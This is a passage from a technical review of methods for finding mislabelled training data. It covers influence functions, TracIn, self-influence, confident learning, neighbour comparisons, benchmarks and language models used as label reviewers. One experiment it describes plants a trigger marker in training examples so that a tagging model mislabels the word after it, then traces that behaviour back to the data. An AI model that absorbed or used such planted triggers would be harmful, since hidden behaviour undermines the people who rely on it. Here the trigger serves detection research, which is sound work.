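A diagonal approximation of the curvature matrix keeps one value per parameter and divides each gradient entry by it. This takes little computation but ignores interactions between parameters. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps some of the interactions within each layer. For a layer with d inputs and q outputs, it replaces a matrix of (dq)² entries with two smaller ones, which describe how the inputs vary together and how the gradients at the outputs vary together. If d and q are both 1,000,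 this reduces a trillion entries to two million. EK-FAC corrects the scale of the approximation with another pass over the data.

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC identifies the directions of curvature exactly and errs only in the amount of curvature along each one, so it leaves out part of EK-FAC's error.

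Many implementations reduce the number of parameters by using gradients from the last layer only. A last layer that turns 512 features into scores for ten classes has 5,130 parameters, few enough to invert the Hessian directly. The estimate treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it misses any effect that a wrong label had on the features.

A developer can get a similar saving by freezing a language model and training only a small addition. The addition can be a tuned prompt, which is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the input. For example, a prompt of twenty vectors with 1,024 numbers each has 20,480 parameters. It can also be a low-rank adapter, which adds small trainable matrices to existing layers. DataInf, a method suited to adapters, avoids inverting a large matrix by swapping the order of inverting and averaging. Its error is smaller when there are fewer parameters.

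**Cosine normalisation** divides the product of two gradients by their lengths, giving a score between −1 and 1. This stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the rankings, but it also discards gradient size, and a large gradient is often a sign of a wrong label. In the ten-record example, the wrong record would score 1 and the correct ones −1, and the difference in size between 0.09 and 0.01 would disappear.

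Normalisation can also create artefacts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested language models and examined the ten training sentences ranked most influential for each of a set of facts. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

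The table gives approximate costs for n training examples, p parameters and one reference case.

| Method | Operations to handle curvature | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | np² + p³ | p² |
| Conjugate gradients, k steps | knp | p |
| LiSSA, k steps with b examples each | kbp | p |
| Diagonal curvature | np | p |
| K-FAC, one layer with d inputs and q outputs | n(d² + q²) + d³ + q³ | d² + q² |
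| TracIn, k checkpoints | none | kp |

Every method also computes the gradient of each training example, which takes about np operations, or knp for TracIn with k checkpoints. Using only the last layer or a tuned prompt reduces p in every row that includes it, but computing the gradients still requires running the whole model.

### Agreement with retraining

In Koh and Liang's first checks, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, even though training hadn't converged.

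Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that predicted and actual influence agreed much less for larger networks. For each network, they took the 40 training examples with the highest influence on a test case, deleted them one at a time, and continued training from the existing parameters. They then compared the predicted and actual rankings of the examples using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for the small network and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.36 for ResNet-50.

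The correlation also depended on the network, how it was trained, and the test case. In a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening such a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For LeNet, an early image network, the correlation was 0.51 on the digit with the highest loss but 0.29 on one with a typical loss. This difference is mildly encouraging for debugging, which usually starts from high-loss cases.

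On the much larger ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was unreliable there. When Basu and colleagues continued training without deleting anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of deleting one image. We therefore can't judge how bad the estimates are from these low correlations.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that three differences accounted for most of the disagreement between influence scores and retraining in their experiments. First, retraining usually starts from scratch, whereas the influence formula describes a move away from the finished model. Second, damping keeps that move small. Third, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. Errors from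 extrapolating in a straight line and from approximating the inverse were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

They concluded that influence scores accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Calculating it involves starting from the trained model and raising the loss on the deleted example, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with each kind of result on handwritten digits.

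| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, so the correlations with retraining are imprecise. They also chose the examples at random, and most random examples hardly affect the model. This probably explains part of why their correlations were lower than those Basu and colleagues found among the 40 top-scoring examples. Basu and colleagues also found that retraining from scratch and from the finished model gave similar results, while Bae and colleagues found a large difference. Basu and colleagues found that deeper networks had worse estimates, but Bae and colleagues found no strong effect of depth.

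Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can still identify mislabelled examples, which is plausible because it shows which examples pull the current model in the wrong direction. But high correlations with the PBRF don't show that deleting an example and retraining from scratch will correct the mistake. The PBRF also keeps the model close to its current predictions, including any it learned from other wrong labels.

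### Groups of examples

Influence scores are additive, so summing the scores of a group's members gives an estimate of the effect of removing the group. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested these sums with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a feature value or a class, and others contained examples that were all harmful or all helpful to one test case.

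The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test case, which are the groups a debugger is looking for. The ten-record example shows why, because the estimate there understates the change in t but overstates the fall in the loss.

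Results were similar for naturally occurring groups. The correlation was 1 when each group contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when each contained the examples from one crowdworker.

The understatement grows as more similar examples are removed. If five of the ten records have the wrong label, t is 0.5 and each wrong record has a gradient of −0.5. Their combined scores predict that removing all five will lower t by 0.25, but the exact change is 0.5. In general, with m wrong labels among the ten, the estimate is 1 − m/10 times the true effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues derive a similar factor for copies of a single example, and show that the shortfall is large when few examples remain that constrain the model in the same way. This situation arises when a labelling rule mislabels nearly every member of a subgroup.

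They also constructed artificial data on which the predicted and actual effects of a group had opposite signs, so the high correlations aren't guaranteed. They tested only logistic regression, so their results don't show what happens in neural networks. More recent work may not show this either, because *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its group estimates for neural networks against the PBRF, not against retraining.

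### More accurate estimators

The choice of layers can matter as much as the formula. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to eight language datasets and fine-tuned four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They calculated scores separately for different groups of layers, removed the 30% of training examples ranked most harmful, and retrained. Early and middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually gave the best results for the larger models, and the final classification layer usually gave the worst. For Mistral 7B, test accuracy differed by 10–15% between the best and worst layers.

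The final layer performed poorly partly because its scores were averaged over many reference cases, which lets a few very large scores dominate and opposite scores cancel. Vitel and Chhabra instead used voting, in which the examples scored as most harmful for each reference case receive votes. With voting, TracIn on the final layer of Mistral 7B rose from twelfth place among the configurations to first. However, their voting method uses only reference cases that the model classifies correctly, so it would have to be changed to work on known mistakes. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer and formula with averaged scores beat removing examples at random.

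Better curvature estimates also improve influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences a good method should find. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the way gradients vary together, did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. No method was reliable on facts, where at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", simple word matching found the right sentences every time, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time. The experiment tested relevance, not label errors, and used one training run per setting.

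The largest recent gain in accuracy comes from differentiating through the whole training process. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) calculates how the final loss on a reference case would change if a training example were given a different weight at every step that used it. The method does not assume that training reached a minimum, and by standard measures it predicts the effect of removing data almost exactly. However, it has to work back through the entire training run, and the original version does so separately for each reference case. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends it to many reference cases at once with compressed calculations.

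Even with an exact derivative, extrapolating in a straight line introduces error. If training reaches the minimum, MAGIC would still predict a change of 0.09 for the ten records with one wrong label, and 0.25 instead of 0.5 when five labels are wrong. This error is negligible for one example in a large dataset, but it may not be for a large group of similar mislabeled examples.

### Why a ranking can be useful when the values are wrong

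An inspector with time to check 100 labels needs to know which 100 to check, but doesn't need to know how much correcting each one would reduce the loss. If every estimate is half the true value, the labels' ranking stays the same. Moderate errors also don't matter much when the scores of good and bad labels are far apart, as they are for the ten records.

The accuracy of the highest scores also matters more than the accuracy of the rest. On a small digit-recognition network trained with weight decay, Basu and colleagues found that predicted effects agreed well with retraining for the 100 most influential examples but much less well for 100 examples further down the ranking. The low correlations they report for larger networks come only from each network's 40 top-scoring examples. A method can order those 40 badly and still separate them from the thousands of examples that have little effect.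 That would be enough for an inspector who checks all 40.

A ranking that helps people find wrong labels may still be a poor guide to which examples to delete automatically. In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments, the correlation between the share of wrong labels removed and the accuracy after retraining was only between 0.4 and 0.7 with averaged scores. Automatic deletion also removes correctly labelled examples that were flagged by mistake, which a person checking each label could keep.

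Even the order of the scores can be wrong if the estimates understate some effects much more than others, which is most likely when the labeling errors are consistent. If one of the ten records has the wrong label, the estimate is that removing it lowers t by 0.09, and the exact drop is 0.1. If nine have the wrong label, the estimate for removing all nine is still 0.09, but the exact drop is 0.9.

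## Ranking suspect labels without a trusted set

The influence scores described so far need a reference case whose label someone has checked. Many developers have too few such cases, or none. They can still rank training labels by how badly each one fits the rest of the data.

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than two dozen methods for ranking suspect labels without a trusted set. Most of them train a model on the suspect data and assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than correct ones. This is reasonable for scattered errors, because correct labels on similar examples contradict each wrong one. But if most examples of some kind have the same wrong label, the few correct labels among them are harder to learn.

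### Self-influence

Self-influence treats each training example as its own reference case. In the notation of the previous section, it is

self-influence of z = ∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Dividing this by n estimates how much the loss on z would rise if a developer removed z and retrained the model. The rise is small when many similar examples have the same label, because the model would predict that label without z. A scattered wrong label scores high because the other examples support a different label, so the model tends to give the wrong label a low probability, which makes the gradient large.

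Among the ten identical records from the previous section, this ranking fails when wrong labels outnumber correct ones. The Hessian is 1, so self-influence is the square of the gradient, (t − y)². With one wrong label, t is 0.1, and the wrong record scores 0.81 while each correct one scores 0.01. With nine wrong labels, t is 0.9, and each wrong record scores 0.01 while the only correct one scores 0.81 and ranks as the most suspect. Ranking by training loss fails in the same way.

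| Wrong labels among ten | Self-influence, wrong record | Self-influence, correct record | Loss, wrong record | Loss, correct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.405 |

TracIn's version of self-influence multiplies the squared length of a record's gradient at each checkpoint by the step size and adds up the results. This doesn't prevent the reversal. With nine wrong labels, checkpoints at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, and a step size of 1, the correct record scores 1.06 and each wrong one scores 0.26.

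Self-influence is exactly twice the loss in this example, so the two rankings are identical. They differ once the examples have different features. For logistic regression with two classes, self-influence is

(1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and x is the list of features. The second factor is large when few training examples resemble x. Suppose a user wrongly marks an email as spam, and the email contains several words that appear nowhere else. The model can fit the wrong label by adjusting its weights for those words, which lowers the loss and hides the error from a ranking by loss. The second factor keeps the self-influence from falling as far. (It also raises the scores of rare examples with correct labels, a problem that a later section covers.)

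### The first detection tests

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter in 2017. They flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 training emails and fitted a logistic regression to the words in each email. They simulated an inspector who worked down a ranking and corrected each flipped label he reached. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, ranking by self-influence uncovered the wrong labels sooner than ranking by training loss, and both did better than a random order. Every email had the same chance of a flip, so the experiment tested only scattered errors.

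Garima and colleagues used more plausible errors in their 2020 test of TracIn. They trained a model on correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained on the altered data fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it must have memorised nearly all the wrong ones. Its accuracy on test images was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% for the network trained on correct labels.

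The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. With influence functions or a third method, representer points, the first 20% contained less than half of them, and in a random order it would have contained a fifth. Someone checking the first 20% of TracIn's ranking would have inspected 10,000 images and found at least 4,000 wrong labels, a precision of about 40%.

Some of TracIn's lead probably comes from its use of earlier checkpoints. The influence functions were computed only on the finished network, in which a memorised wrong label has only a small gradient. TracIn also used checkpoints from before the network had memorised everything. The 30th checkpoint exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th was better for trucks. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn also did better on handwritten digits, where the network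 fitted only 89.94% of the altered training labels.

This test is often a better guide to real data than uniform flips, since people confuse similar classes. But it doesn't test errors that dominate a group, because with 10% of labels changed, a mislabelled truck is usually among many correctly labelled ones.

### Comparing influence signals

Influence scores can change a lot between training runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of a 1. One of these images received a much higher influence score when it came earlier.

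The f-INE method treats influence as a statistical test. During training, it repeatedly measures how well the gradient on a reference case lines up with the gradients on random batches of training examples, some that include the example being examined and some that leave it out. The score measures how easily the two sets of measurements can be told apart. To look for wrong labels, the researchers used each example as its own reference case.

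On digits with 20% of labels flipped at random, f-INE's recall was on average 3.83% better than influence functions', 13.85% better than TRAK's, and only 0.05% better than TracIn's. TRAK is a method that compresses gradients and combines several trained models. On CIFAR-10, f-INE was again level with TracIn, and it beat influence functions by 14.04% and TRAK by 10.21%. Its recall also varied less across three training runs than that of the other methods. f-INE's results are therefore more repeatable than TracIn's, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to find more wrong labels.

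Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of ranking training examples from the same influence estimate, TracIn on the last layer. One is self-influence. The other three measure a training example's effect on a validation set and assume that the validation labels are correct, so they need more checked data than self-influence does. Marginal influence sums the effects on all validation examples. Average absolute influence takes the mean of their absolute values. GD-class sums the effects separately for each class and takes the lowest total.

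The tests covered three tabular datasets, with networks trained from scratch, and three image datasets, with pretrained networks. Each experiment used a tenth of the dataset and was repeated with five random seeds. Self-influence was the best signal for uniform flips on both kinds of data. The signals generally worked better on the pretrained image networks. In tests with error rates from 1% to 30%, self-influence's F1 score was lower when errors were rarer. The score also fell substantially when only one class contained errors, especially for networks trained from scratch.

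Marginal influence did worst because effects with opposite signs cancel. If a mislabelled picture raises the total loss on validation dogs by 3 and lowers it on validation cats by 3, its marginal influence is zero. Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation, but then a very helpful example scores as high as a very harmful one.

Some of the drop in F1 for errors in a single class could come from there being fewer errors, rather than from consistent errors being harder to find. If a tenth of the labels are wrong in only one of ten equal classes, 1% of all labels are wrong, compared with 10% if every class has that error rate. Because Myrtakis and colleagues always flagged as many examples as there were errors, the F1 of random guessing would fall from 0.10 to 0.01.

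Another of their experiments, presented as a test of anomaly detection, is more informative about consistent errors. They mixed pictures from a different dataset into the training data, such as clothing among handwritten digits, and gave them a label from the existing classes. A pretrained network learned to reproduce the label on these pictures with 100% accuracy, and none of the four signals could separate them from the clean data. This isn't an ordinary label error, because a shirt has no correct label among the digits. But the added pictures do form a recognisable group in which every label is wrong, and self-influence missed them, as expected from the ten-record example.

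### Confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) compares each label with the predictions of a model that never trained on that example. It works with any classifier that produces predicted probabilities.

1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and use it to predict class probabilities. Every example then has predictions from a model that couldn't have memorised its label.
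2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it.
3. For each pair of classes, count the examples that have the first class as their label but whose probability for the second class reaches the second class's threshold. If an example reaches several thresholds, count it only under the most probable of those classes.
4. Scale the counts up to the size of each class. This gives an estimate of how many labels in the class are wrong. Flag that many, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability.

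Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for harmless comments and 0.7 for toxic ones, because the model usually assigns lower probabilities to the toxic class, even for toxic comments. A comment labelled harmless with a toxic probability of 0.75 counts as a likely error, but one labelled toxic with a harmless probability of 0.8 doesn't. Although the model rates the second comment as more likely harmless than toxic, 0.8 is low for a harmless comment and falls below the 0.9 threshold.

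Now suppose that 1,000 comments have the label "harmless", that 720 of them count as harmless and 80 as toxic, and that the other 200 reach neither threshold. A tenth of the 800 counted comments look wrong, so the method estimates 100 errors among the 1,000 and flags the 100 comments with the lowest harmless probability. It thus chooses its own stopping point, which self-influence can't do. (Several variants of the last step exist, including one that simply flags the examples counted as errors in step 3.)

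Held-out predictions keep a wrong label from raising its own predicted probability, but other records with the same wrong label can still raise it. In the example of the ten identical records, nine of them mislabeled, holding out a mislabeled record leaves eight of the other nine with the same wrong label, so its recorded label gets a probability of 8/9. Holding out the correctly labeled record leaves only mislabeled ones, so its label gets a probability of zero and confident learning flags it.

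The class-by-class counts do help with one kind of systematic error, where annotators regularly mistake one class for another. If they often label wolves as huskies, the count for that pair will be high, which raises the estimated number of errors among examples labelled husky. This works only if the model can still recognise the mislabelled wolves, which requires enough correctly labelled wolves to learn from.

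### Comparing labels with those of similar examples

A simpler method looks up the examples most similar to a given one and checks whether they have the same label. If only two of its twenty nearest neighbours do, the label is suspect. SimiFeat, a well-known version, assumes that examples with similar features usually belong to the same class. It needs features that place examples of the same class close together, but not a classifier trained on the suspect labels. Like the other methods, it fails on the ten records with nine wrong labels, because all nine neighbours of the correctly labelled record have the wrong label.

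Outside examples can prevent this reversal. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) took the neighbours from 1,000 validation examples, measuring similarity in the features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. They altered only the training labels, so the planted errors didn't affect the validation labels. Their method therefore needs some reliable labels.

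Their experiments compare scattered errors with two kinds of consistent ones at the same error rate. For the scattered errors, they gave some examples a random wrong label. For the consistent ones, they either moved examples from each class to one fixed partner class or relabelled examples that lay close together. The table shows the detection accuracy of their better method on web search results in eight topics. They fine-tuned BERT on the wrong labels but used Llama-3.1-8B, a newer and larger language model, without this training.

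| Source of features | Error rate | Random class | Fixed partner class | Dense cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| BERT | 20% | 93.1% | 92.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

With BERT, label errors that always changed a class to the same partner class were no harder to find than random ones. This makes sense because, at these error rates, most examples in every class kept their correct label. Errors in a dense cluster were much harder to find, even though the neighbours used for comparison came from data without planted errors. Training on the wrong labels may have moved the cluster towards the wrong class in BERT's feature space, so that its nearest neighbours there had that class's label.

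The Llama results fit this explanation. Llama's features were worse overall because they had not been adapted to the eight topics, but its disadvantage on clustered errors was only about 6 points at a 5% error rate and disappeared at 20%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best. A direct test would compare BERT's features before and after training on the wrong labels.

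Dang and colleagues also tested three scores related to confident learning, which all start from the probability of the recorded label. These did well on random and partner-class errors but poorly on clustered errors. Gradient-based methods, including influence functions and TracIn, were inconsistent on all three kinds of error. The neighbour method was also weaker on film reviews, which have only two classes, scoring between 65.0% and 78.8% on random errors and between 55.6% and 63.2% on clustered ones.

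### Benchmarks across methods

The AQuA benchmark of Goswami and colleagues compares SimiFeat and confident learning with two methods that use a network's behaviour during training. Area under the margin (AUM) takes the network's raw score for the recorded label, subtracts its highest score for any other class, and combines these differences over the course of training. The result tends to be small or negative for a wrong label because training on similar examples raises the network's score for the right class. CINCER uses the same kind of signal but also looks for a training example that contradicts the suspect one, so that a human reviewer can compare the two.

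Goswami and colleagues planted label errors at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. They rank SimiFeat first overall, CINCER a close second and confident learning last. The table averages their detection scores over 16 datasets.

| Method | Uniform flips | Class-dependent errors | Feature-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 78.4 | 77.1 | 72.4 |
| CINCER | 79.0 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| AUM | 75.5 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
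| Confident learning | 53.7 | 57.3 | 52.4 |

These scores look higher than they should because they are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 for finding wrong labels with the F1 for recognising correct ones, each weighted by that kind of label's share of the data. When errors are rare, the score therefore depends mostly on the correct labels. A method that never flags anything would score 97.0 at an error rate of 2%, 85.3 at 10% and 45.0 at 40%, for an average of 75.8.

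AUM's score for uniform flips was between 73.3 and 76.0 on all 16 datasets, so it probably flagged almost nothing with the settings in this benchmark. SimiFeat and CINCER beat the score for flagging nothing by only about 3 points on average, although CINCER reached 91.6 on a dataset of bean varieties. Goswami and colleagues avoided extensive tuning because a real user wouldn't know which labels are wrong, so better settings might change the ranking of the methods.

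Confident learning did much worse than flagging nothing, so it must have flagged many correct labels. Its lowest score for uniform flips, 16.3, was on a dataset for recognising crops from satellite measurements, where classifiers reached an F1 of only 39.1 even without planted errors. When predictions are that poor, disagreement with a label is weak evidence against it. On the chest X-rays mentioned in the first section, confident learning instead flagged too few labels, so its stopping point needs to be checked for flagging either too many or too few.

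Goswami and colleagues conclude that class-dependent and feature-dependent errors are harder to detect than uniform ones, but their averages don't establish this for feature-dependent errors. SimiFeat and AUM both score 6 points lower on feature-dependent errors than on uniform ones, and SimiFeat leads by about 3 points in both cases. AUM's scores again hardly vary between datasets. If AUM flagged almost nothing for either type of error, its lower score probably means that the feature-dependent procedure introduced somewhat more errors.

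George and colleagues designed a benchmark closer to the problem of consistent errors. It has 19 text and tabular datasets, each with correct labels and labels from real labelling rules, which were wrong for 3% to 50% of examples. For comparison, they also gave a random label to 30% of the examples in each dataset. In a two-class dataset, about half of these random labels are right by chance, so only about 15% of labels are wrong. Many of the labelling rules made more errors than that, so a difference in detection between the two conditions may be partly due to the number of errors as well as their pattern.

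They also consider it safe for an ideal detector to treat a label as true, and the exceptions as errors, if an area of the data contains many similar examples and nearly all of them have that label. If two labels are equally common there, the data can't show which is right. When a rule mislabels a whole area, nearly all the examples there have the same wrong label, so the detector treats that label as true and any correct labels as errors.

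Choosing a cut-off raises a similar difficulty. AUM assigns a random selection of training examples to an invented extra class, then flags real labels that score like these known errors. George and colleagues point out that this assumes the real errors behave like the planted ones. Because the planted errors are random, consistent errors would probably score much more like correct labels and escape the cut-off.

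### Language models as reviewers

A language model can assess an example using what it learned from other data, so its assessment doesn't depend on the suspect labels unless it was fine-tuned on them or given them as examples. This helps a lot when the errors are consistent, because the model can flag a label even if every similar training example has the same one.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to look for mistakes in existing text datasets and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. The models' rejections of labels were more reliable when the models were more confident. Over two thirds of the labels they rejected with more than 95% confidence were human errors. The other rejections at that confidence level, up to a third, were mistaken or debatable, though current models are considerably stronger than those of 2024.

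A reviewer's disagreement with a label doesn't show which of them is right. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had a language model label 7,838 texts that people had already labelled for hate speech. The model disagreed with 1,066 of the human labels (13.6%), and the study counts these as the model's errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* would have treated many of them as possible human errors.

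The model classified only 270 texts as harmless that people had labelled hateful, and most of the other disagreements went the opposite way. This imbalance could mean that the model applies a broader definition of hate speech than the annotators did. In that case, relabelling all 1,066 texts would replace the annotators' definition with the model's, so a developer should settle the definition before correcting any labels.

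Using many models gives stronger evidence. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical method that examiners use to analyse exam questions, treating language models as the candidates and benchmark items as the questions. A common sign of a wrong answer key is that strong candidates get a question "wrong" more often than weak ones. Of the items the audit flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Precision was 95% among the 200 top-ranked items.

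The audit traced errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from earlier datasets, and ambiguous items. This is the best sign in the recent work that model reviewers can find consistent errors, although the audit covered test labels rather than training labels. Recall may still be modest. If 50 items were flagged in a benchmark of 1,000, these rates would mean that about 40 of the flagged items were bad and about 28 other bad items were missed.

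Much of this advantage disappears if a similar model produced the labels. Suppose a model labels 1,000 examples and gets 100 wrong, and the reviewing model would make the same mistake on 70 of them. A developer who checks every disagreement can find at most 30 of the errors, because the two models agree on the other 70.

A checker is most likely to share the labeller's misconceptions when both are the same model. *ACT as Human* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs, and its labelling procedure worked better when a different model did the checking. Using a checker from another company is a sensible precaution, but the two models can still share misconceptions if they were trained on much of the same text.

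The reviewer's instructions also matter. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini label tutors' remarks and then check either their own labels or one another's. The checking model sees the original label and the reasons for it before deciding whether to keep or revise it. A plausible but wrong explanation could sway the checking model, so a developer who wants an independent opinion can have it label the example before it sees the first answer.

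## Tracing known mistakes back to training labels

Besides asking a language model, a developer can use a trusted set as outside evidence about the training labels. A wrong labeling rule can mislabel a whole region of the training data without affecting the trusted labels there. Koh and Liang used self-influence on their spam filter because they assumed no access to the test set. A developer trying to fix a classifier often has more evidence than that, because they already have some cases it gets wrong.

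### The procedure

1. Collect cases that the classifier gets wrong and sort them by the kind of mistake, such as sports teams marked as places.
2. Check the label of each case by hand, and drop any case where the classifier was right after all. The rest are the reference cases.
3. Calculate the influence score of every training example on the reference cases.
4. Combine these scores into one number per training example, for instance by averaging.
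5. Inspect the training examples from the top of the ranking down and correct the wrong labels.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on auditing the written instructions for labelling by language models, describes a workable routine for the first two steps. Auditors tabulate, for each pair of classes, how often the model predicts one in place of the other, and pick out the main confusions. They review five cases of each, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear. They examine each case's text, instructions, recorded label and prediction together before deciding where the fault lies. They treat any reasons the model gives for its prediction only as supplementary information.

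It is tempting to skip the label check, but a reference case with the wrong label can make correctly labelled training examples look harmful.

### Ten records with nine wrong labels

In the example of the ten identical records, nine had the wrong label, and self-influence ranked the only correct record as the most suspect. One trusted case is enough to correct this ranking. Suppose it has the same features as the records and the correct label 0. The model outputs t = 0.9, so the gradient of the loss is 0.9 on the trusted case and the correct record, and −0.1 on each wrong record. The Hessian is 1, so a record's influence score is minus the product of its gradient and the trusted case's gradient. Each wrong record scores +0.09 and the correct one scores −0.81.

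In general, a wrong record scores t(1 − t) and a correct one scores −t².

| Wrong labels among ten | Influence score, wrong record | Influence score, correct record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 | +0.09 | −0.81 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

The order is right as long as at least one correct label remains. If all ten are wrong, the model reproduces them exactly, so every record's gradient is zero, and so is every score. Real classifiers rarely fit their labels that perfectly, and Han and Tsvetkov found almost half of the mislabelled veiled insults even though every veiled insult in their training data had the wrong label. But a network that memorises its labels fits them almost exactly, which leaves its gradients close to zero.

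### Random and systematic errors in the same news stories

*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of error directly, using CoNLL, a collection of news stories with labeled names. Its annotators had tagged the city of Durban as a person, and they often tagged sports teams as places. Models trained on their labels also tag teams such as Manchester United as places.

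Jain and colleagues first looked for existing errors in CoNLL, using other researchers' corrected version as the answer key. With ten corrected examples as reference cases, influence scores found the faulty documents efficiently, but so did ranking documents by their average loss. Because CoNLL contains both careless slips and the regular confusion about teams, this test couldn't show whether the methods were finding different kinds of error.

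For the next test, the researchers started from the corrected version and planted both kinds of labelling error. In 20 of the 105 training documents about soccer, they relabelled a word as a place whenever it was marked as part of an organisation's name and was also the name of a city. In 100 other documents, they gave every name a random label. They used 10 soccer documents from the validation set as reference cases, and compared influence scores with simpler rankings by loss, gradient length and the model's uncertainty.

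Influence was slightly worse than the simple rankings at finding the 100 documents with random labels, but much better at finding the 20 documents with mislabelled teams.

This is the most direct evidence that tracing from known mistakes suits systematic errors, but the design probably exaggerates the advantage. All the reference cases were about soccer. A method that ranked every soccer document first, even if it couldn't detect errors, would find the 20 faulty ones with 19% precision, compared with about 2% for a random ordering of all 879 training documents. The simple rankings also had to find those 20 among 100 documents full of random labels, which probably had higher losses and took the top places. That is a real drawback for someone tracing one particular mistake, but we can't tell from this experiment whether influence would beat loss if the mislabelled teams were the only errors.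 And since 85 of the 105 soccer documents kept their correct labels, the experiment doesn't test the case where wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

### Finding the faulty label within a document

A news story can contain dozens of names, most of them correctly labelled. The influence of the whole story mixes the effects of all these labels. Jain and colleagues therefore also calculated segment influence, the effect of the labels on one stretch of training text, a, on the prediction for one stretch of reference text, c:

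segment influence of a on c = −∇L(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(a).

L(a) is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the labels on a, given the text and all its other labels. Removing a stretch means treating its labels as unknown while keeping the rest of the document. On a simple linear model, predicted changes in loss correlated at 0.89 with the actual changes after retraining. For larger models, Jain and colleagues scored single words, used only the final layer's parameters and left out the Hessian.

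In the soccer experiment, whole-document influence did almost as well as segment influence, possibly because a soccer report names many teams, so the same error recurs throughout the document.

The difference was much larger when the error was a small part of the text. In one test, Jain and colleagues planted a marker in a random 10% of the training examples, which taught the model to label the word after it as a person. They then put the marker into validation examples and traced the resulting predictions back to the training data. The top result from segment influence was always a word next to a marker, while the top example from whole-example influence contained the marker only 26.3% of the time.

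They also found a naturally occurring systematic inconsistency in EBM-NLP, a collection of clinical trial summaries in which crowd workers had marked the treatments. Some workers included the dose and others left it out. The medical experts who labelled the test set always left it out, so a model trained on the crowd workers' labels made apparent mistakes on doses.

For each of these mistakes, Jain and colleagues looked at the most helpful and most harmful training examples. The pair shows the inconsistency if the helpful example leaves a dose out and the harmful one includes one. They compared this method with a nearest-neighbour search, which retrieves the training words that the model represents most similarly to the misclassified word.

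| Method | Conflict visible in the two examples | Conflict visible in the two top-ranked words |
|---|---|---|
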